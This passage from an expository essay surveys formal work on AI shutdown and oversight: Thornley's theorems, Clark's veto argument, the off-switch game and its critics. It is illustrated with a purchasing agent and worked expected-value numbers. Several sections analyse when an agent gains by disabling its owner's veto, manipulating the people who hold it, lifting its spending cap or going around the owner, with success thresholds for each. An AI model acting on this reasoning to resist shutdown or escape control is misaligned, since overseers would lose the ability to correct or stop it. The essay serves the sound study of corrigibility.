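Thorstad objects that Thornley's kind of agent performs worse. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such agents to collect coins in gridworlds where pressing a button makes the game longer. In Thorstad's example, the game ends after two steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds three more steps and lets it collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. Thornley's kind picks a game length at random, and would go on doing so however many coins it could collect in the extra steps. An owner who decides how long the agent runs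 may not mind this. It would be more of a problem if the agent had to keep itself running, for example by paying the rent on its own server.

### Replacing the button with another restriction

The proof of Thornley's first theorem does not depend on P involving shutdown. P could instead be the agent's prospect if the owner cuts the agent's budget, withdraws a permission or gives it a new goal. In the last case, the agent can predict what it would do with the new goal and judge the result by its present preferences. The theorem also applies to a cap already in force, if P is the prospect in which the cap remains tomorrow and U is the prospect in which it is gone.

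The result also applies to hidden information. If the six assumptions hold, an agent that would benefit from seeing a price list will act to raise its chance of seeing it.

The fit is poor when the agent's choice changes something besides the probabilities. For example, lifting the workshop's cap takes a day in which no parts arrive, and an owner who notices may trust the agent less from then on. The fit is also poor for agents that don't account for overrides. A Q-learning agent values each action as though its later choices will go through unaltered, so it violates the second assumption, which requires the agent to predict correctly what it will get.

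Where the model does fit, the agent's behavior depends on whether it prefers U to P. An agent that needs only basic parts is indifferent to the cap, so it has no reason under the theorem to lift it. But even a small benefit from lifting the cap would end this indifference.

Thornley's remedy doesn't automatically carry over to caps, because an agent may be able to lift a cap without changing how long it runs. An agent with preferences only between lives of the same length could therefore still lift its cap. Thornley notes, crediting Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that similar conditions could apply wherever we want an agent to have preferences within each of several contexts but not between them. For caps, the two contexts would be "cap in force" and "cap lifted".

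If an attempt to lift the cap can fail, and the owner might raise it even if the agent does nothing, then either context could follow from either action. The lost day makes lifting worse in both contexts, so the agent leaves the cap alone. But if lifting is certain to work and the cap is certain to stay otherwise, the two actions have no context in common. The agent then has no preference between them and chooses at random, so it will sometimes lift the cap. Choosing at random might be acceptable between lengths of life, but few owners would want a spending limit that holds only some of the time.

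### The cost of a standing veto

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, starts from the possibility that people will intervene at any time. Suppose the workshop's agent would score 100 points if nobody could stop it, but there is a 5% chance that the owner will intervene, which would reduce the score by 40 points on average. The possibility of intervention lowers the agent's expected score by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, to 98. The more likely the owner is to intervene, the lower the expected score, whether the points are for drones, paperclips or proofs.

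Clark concedes that the claim is nearly true by definition once its conditions are met. The goal must take time to achieve, its achievement must depend on the agent continuing to operate with that goal, and it must be achievable without people continuing to exist and do well. The comparison holds everything else fixed, including the power, hardware and money that people supply.

The most demanding condition is that the agent treats its goal as settled. In Clark's sense, this means it doesn't expect being overridden to teach it anything about what it should do, or to catch a mistake it would otherwise make. An agent that is certain it should build drones but knows it sometimes orders the wrong motor doesn't meet this condition, because an owner who cancels bad orders helps it build more drones.

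A goal of promoting human welfare rules out getting rid of humanity, but Clark argues that the agent could still have a reason to manipulate the few people who hold the veto. If the goal adds up everyone's welfare, harm to a handful of overseers hardly affects the total. Clark's conclusion doesn't follow if the goal forbids the agent from ever violating their autonomy, or counts the loss of human control as a harm to everyone.

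None of this yet predicts what an agent will do. Clark lists four broad responses to a veto: accepting it, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold it, and removing it. The agent has a reason to do more than accept the veto only if one of the other three would gain it more than it gives up. If none would, Clark points out, the agent still loses value but has no reason to act on that loss.

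Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of disabling the owner's veto, and a failed attempt provokes an intervention that loses the agent 60 points. Success saves the agent the 2 points it was losing to the veto. Failure leaves it 58 points worse off than if it had accepted the veto. On average, the attempt loses 0.1 × 58 − 0.9 × 2 = 4 points, and it is worthwhile only if the agent is at least about 97% sure of success. If the owner trusts the agent and there is only a 0.5% chance of an intervention, the agent has to be more than 99.6% sure. Persuading the owner to intervene less often might still be worthwhile, because a failed attempt at persuasion is less likely to provoke a severe response.

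Clark also tested whether language models would reach the argument's conclusion unaided. Clark gave eight leading models the premises in abstract form, with no scenario, and asked what followed. In 60 of 79 answers, the models concluded that the agent had a reason to make intervention less likely or less harmful to its goal. In an earlier trial, three of the eight did not reach this conclusion because the premises described the override as outside the agent's control. Clark points out that the experiment is not evidence about the goals of any deployed system. The earlier trial does illustrate that a veto can set back an agent's goal without giving the agent an incentive to weaken it, if the agent can't affect the veto.

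### An agent that is unsure of its goal

The conclusion can reverse if the goal isn't settled. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever its human user wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off-switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

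Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a $5,000 order, far above its cap. It estimates a 60% chance that the order is worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Placing the order without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the agent asks first, and the owner always knows whether the order is good, the owner will approve it only if it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

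Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent with this aim never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human's decision, and does strictly better if it thinks its plan might be either good or bad. Such a human allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, which is what the agent wants in either case.

The advantage shrinks when the owner makes mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, the agent gains 10 points in 0.6 × (1 − e) of cases and loses 10 in 0.4 × e of cases, for an average of 6 − 10e. This falls below 2 when the owner errs more than 40% of the time. If the owner answers at random, e is 50% and asking earns an average of only 1 point.

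The agent's own confidence determines how many mistakes it will tolerate.

| Agent's probability that the order is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an unerring owner | Highest error rate at which asking is no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, a good order gains as much as a bad one loses, so the agent asks the owner when it thinks the owner is wrong less often than the agent would be acting alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that an agent with no doubts asks only an owner who never makes mistakes.

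Large possible losses make the agent more willing to ask. If the order has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −100, acting at once has an expected value of 4.5, and asking is better unless the owner errs more than about 34% of the time. This supports Thorstad's point that an agent should take a warning of catastrophe seriously even when it is fairly confident, as long as it shares the human's view of what would be catastrophic.

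Human errors may also be less frequent when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who mostly errs in unimportant situations, but they accept that some people shouldn't have access to an off-switch. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

Designers can't just make an agent as unsure as possible, because an agent that exaggerates its doubts will waste good opportunities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such an agent lost more value when it had more actions to choose from. The purchasing agent would have to know enough to propose sensible orders while being unsure whether particular ones are good.

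### When the agent stops deferring

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two reasons why an agent uncertain about our preferences might still not defer to us. The first is that it might not value learning. The off-switch result relies on the same kind of reasoning as Good's theorem about free information, which rests on assumptions that can fail. For instance, Gallow's paperclip agent would give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning a prediction. An agent that viewed its owner's decision similarly would have a reason to act before the owner decided.

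Neth's second reason is that an agent that does value learning might not be certain that it will learn our actual preferences. Suppose the purchasing agent suspects that the owner approves or rejects orders for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as who else is in the room. If these decisions amount to coin tosses, asking is worth 1 instead of 6 to the agent that gives the order a 60% chance of being good. That agent will still ask unless it is more than 80% sure that the owner decides this way. An agent that gives the order a 95% chance does better to act at once if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the owner decides this way.

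Even a perfectly rational owner may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to people who don't know everything the agent knows, and finds that the agent sometimes avoids shutdown when both play optimally. Suppose the purchasing agent knows that an expensive motor will last ten years, while the owner can see only the price and would sensibly reject it. If the agent can't explain this, asking the owner is worth 0 and going around the owner is worth 10. Explaining would solve the problem in this case, but limited communication can also make an agent defer less. More communication never lowers the value the two can expect to achieve together, so an owner who judged the arrangement only by its results might not notice the agent deferring less.

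Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that their agent can learn about its goal only from the human's decision about the off-switch. Suppose the purchasing agent could instead disable the owner's control, run a free and perfectly reliable test of the order, and then decide for itself. That would be worth 6, while asking an owner who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. The agent is still unsure of its goal and still aims to do what the owner wants, but it can now learn what that is without asking the owner.
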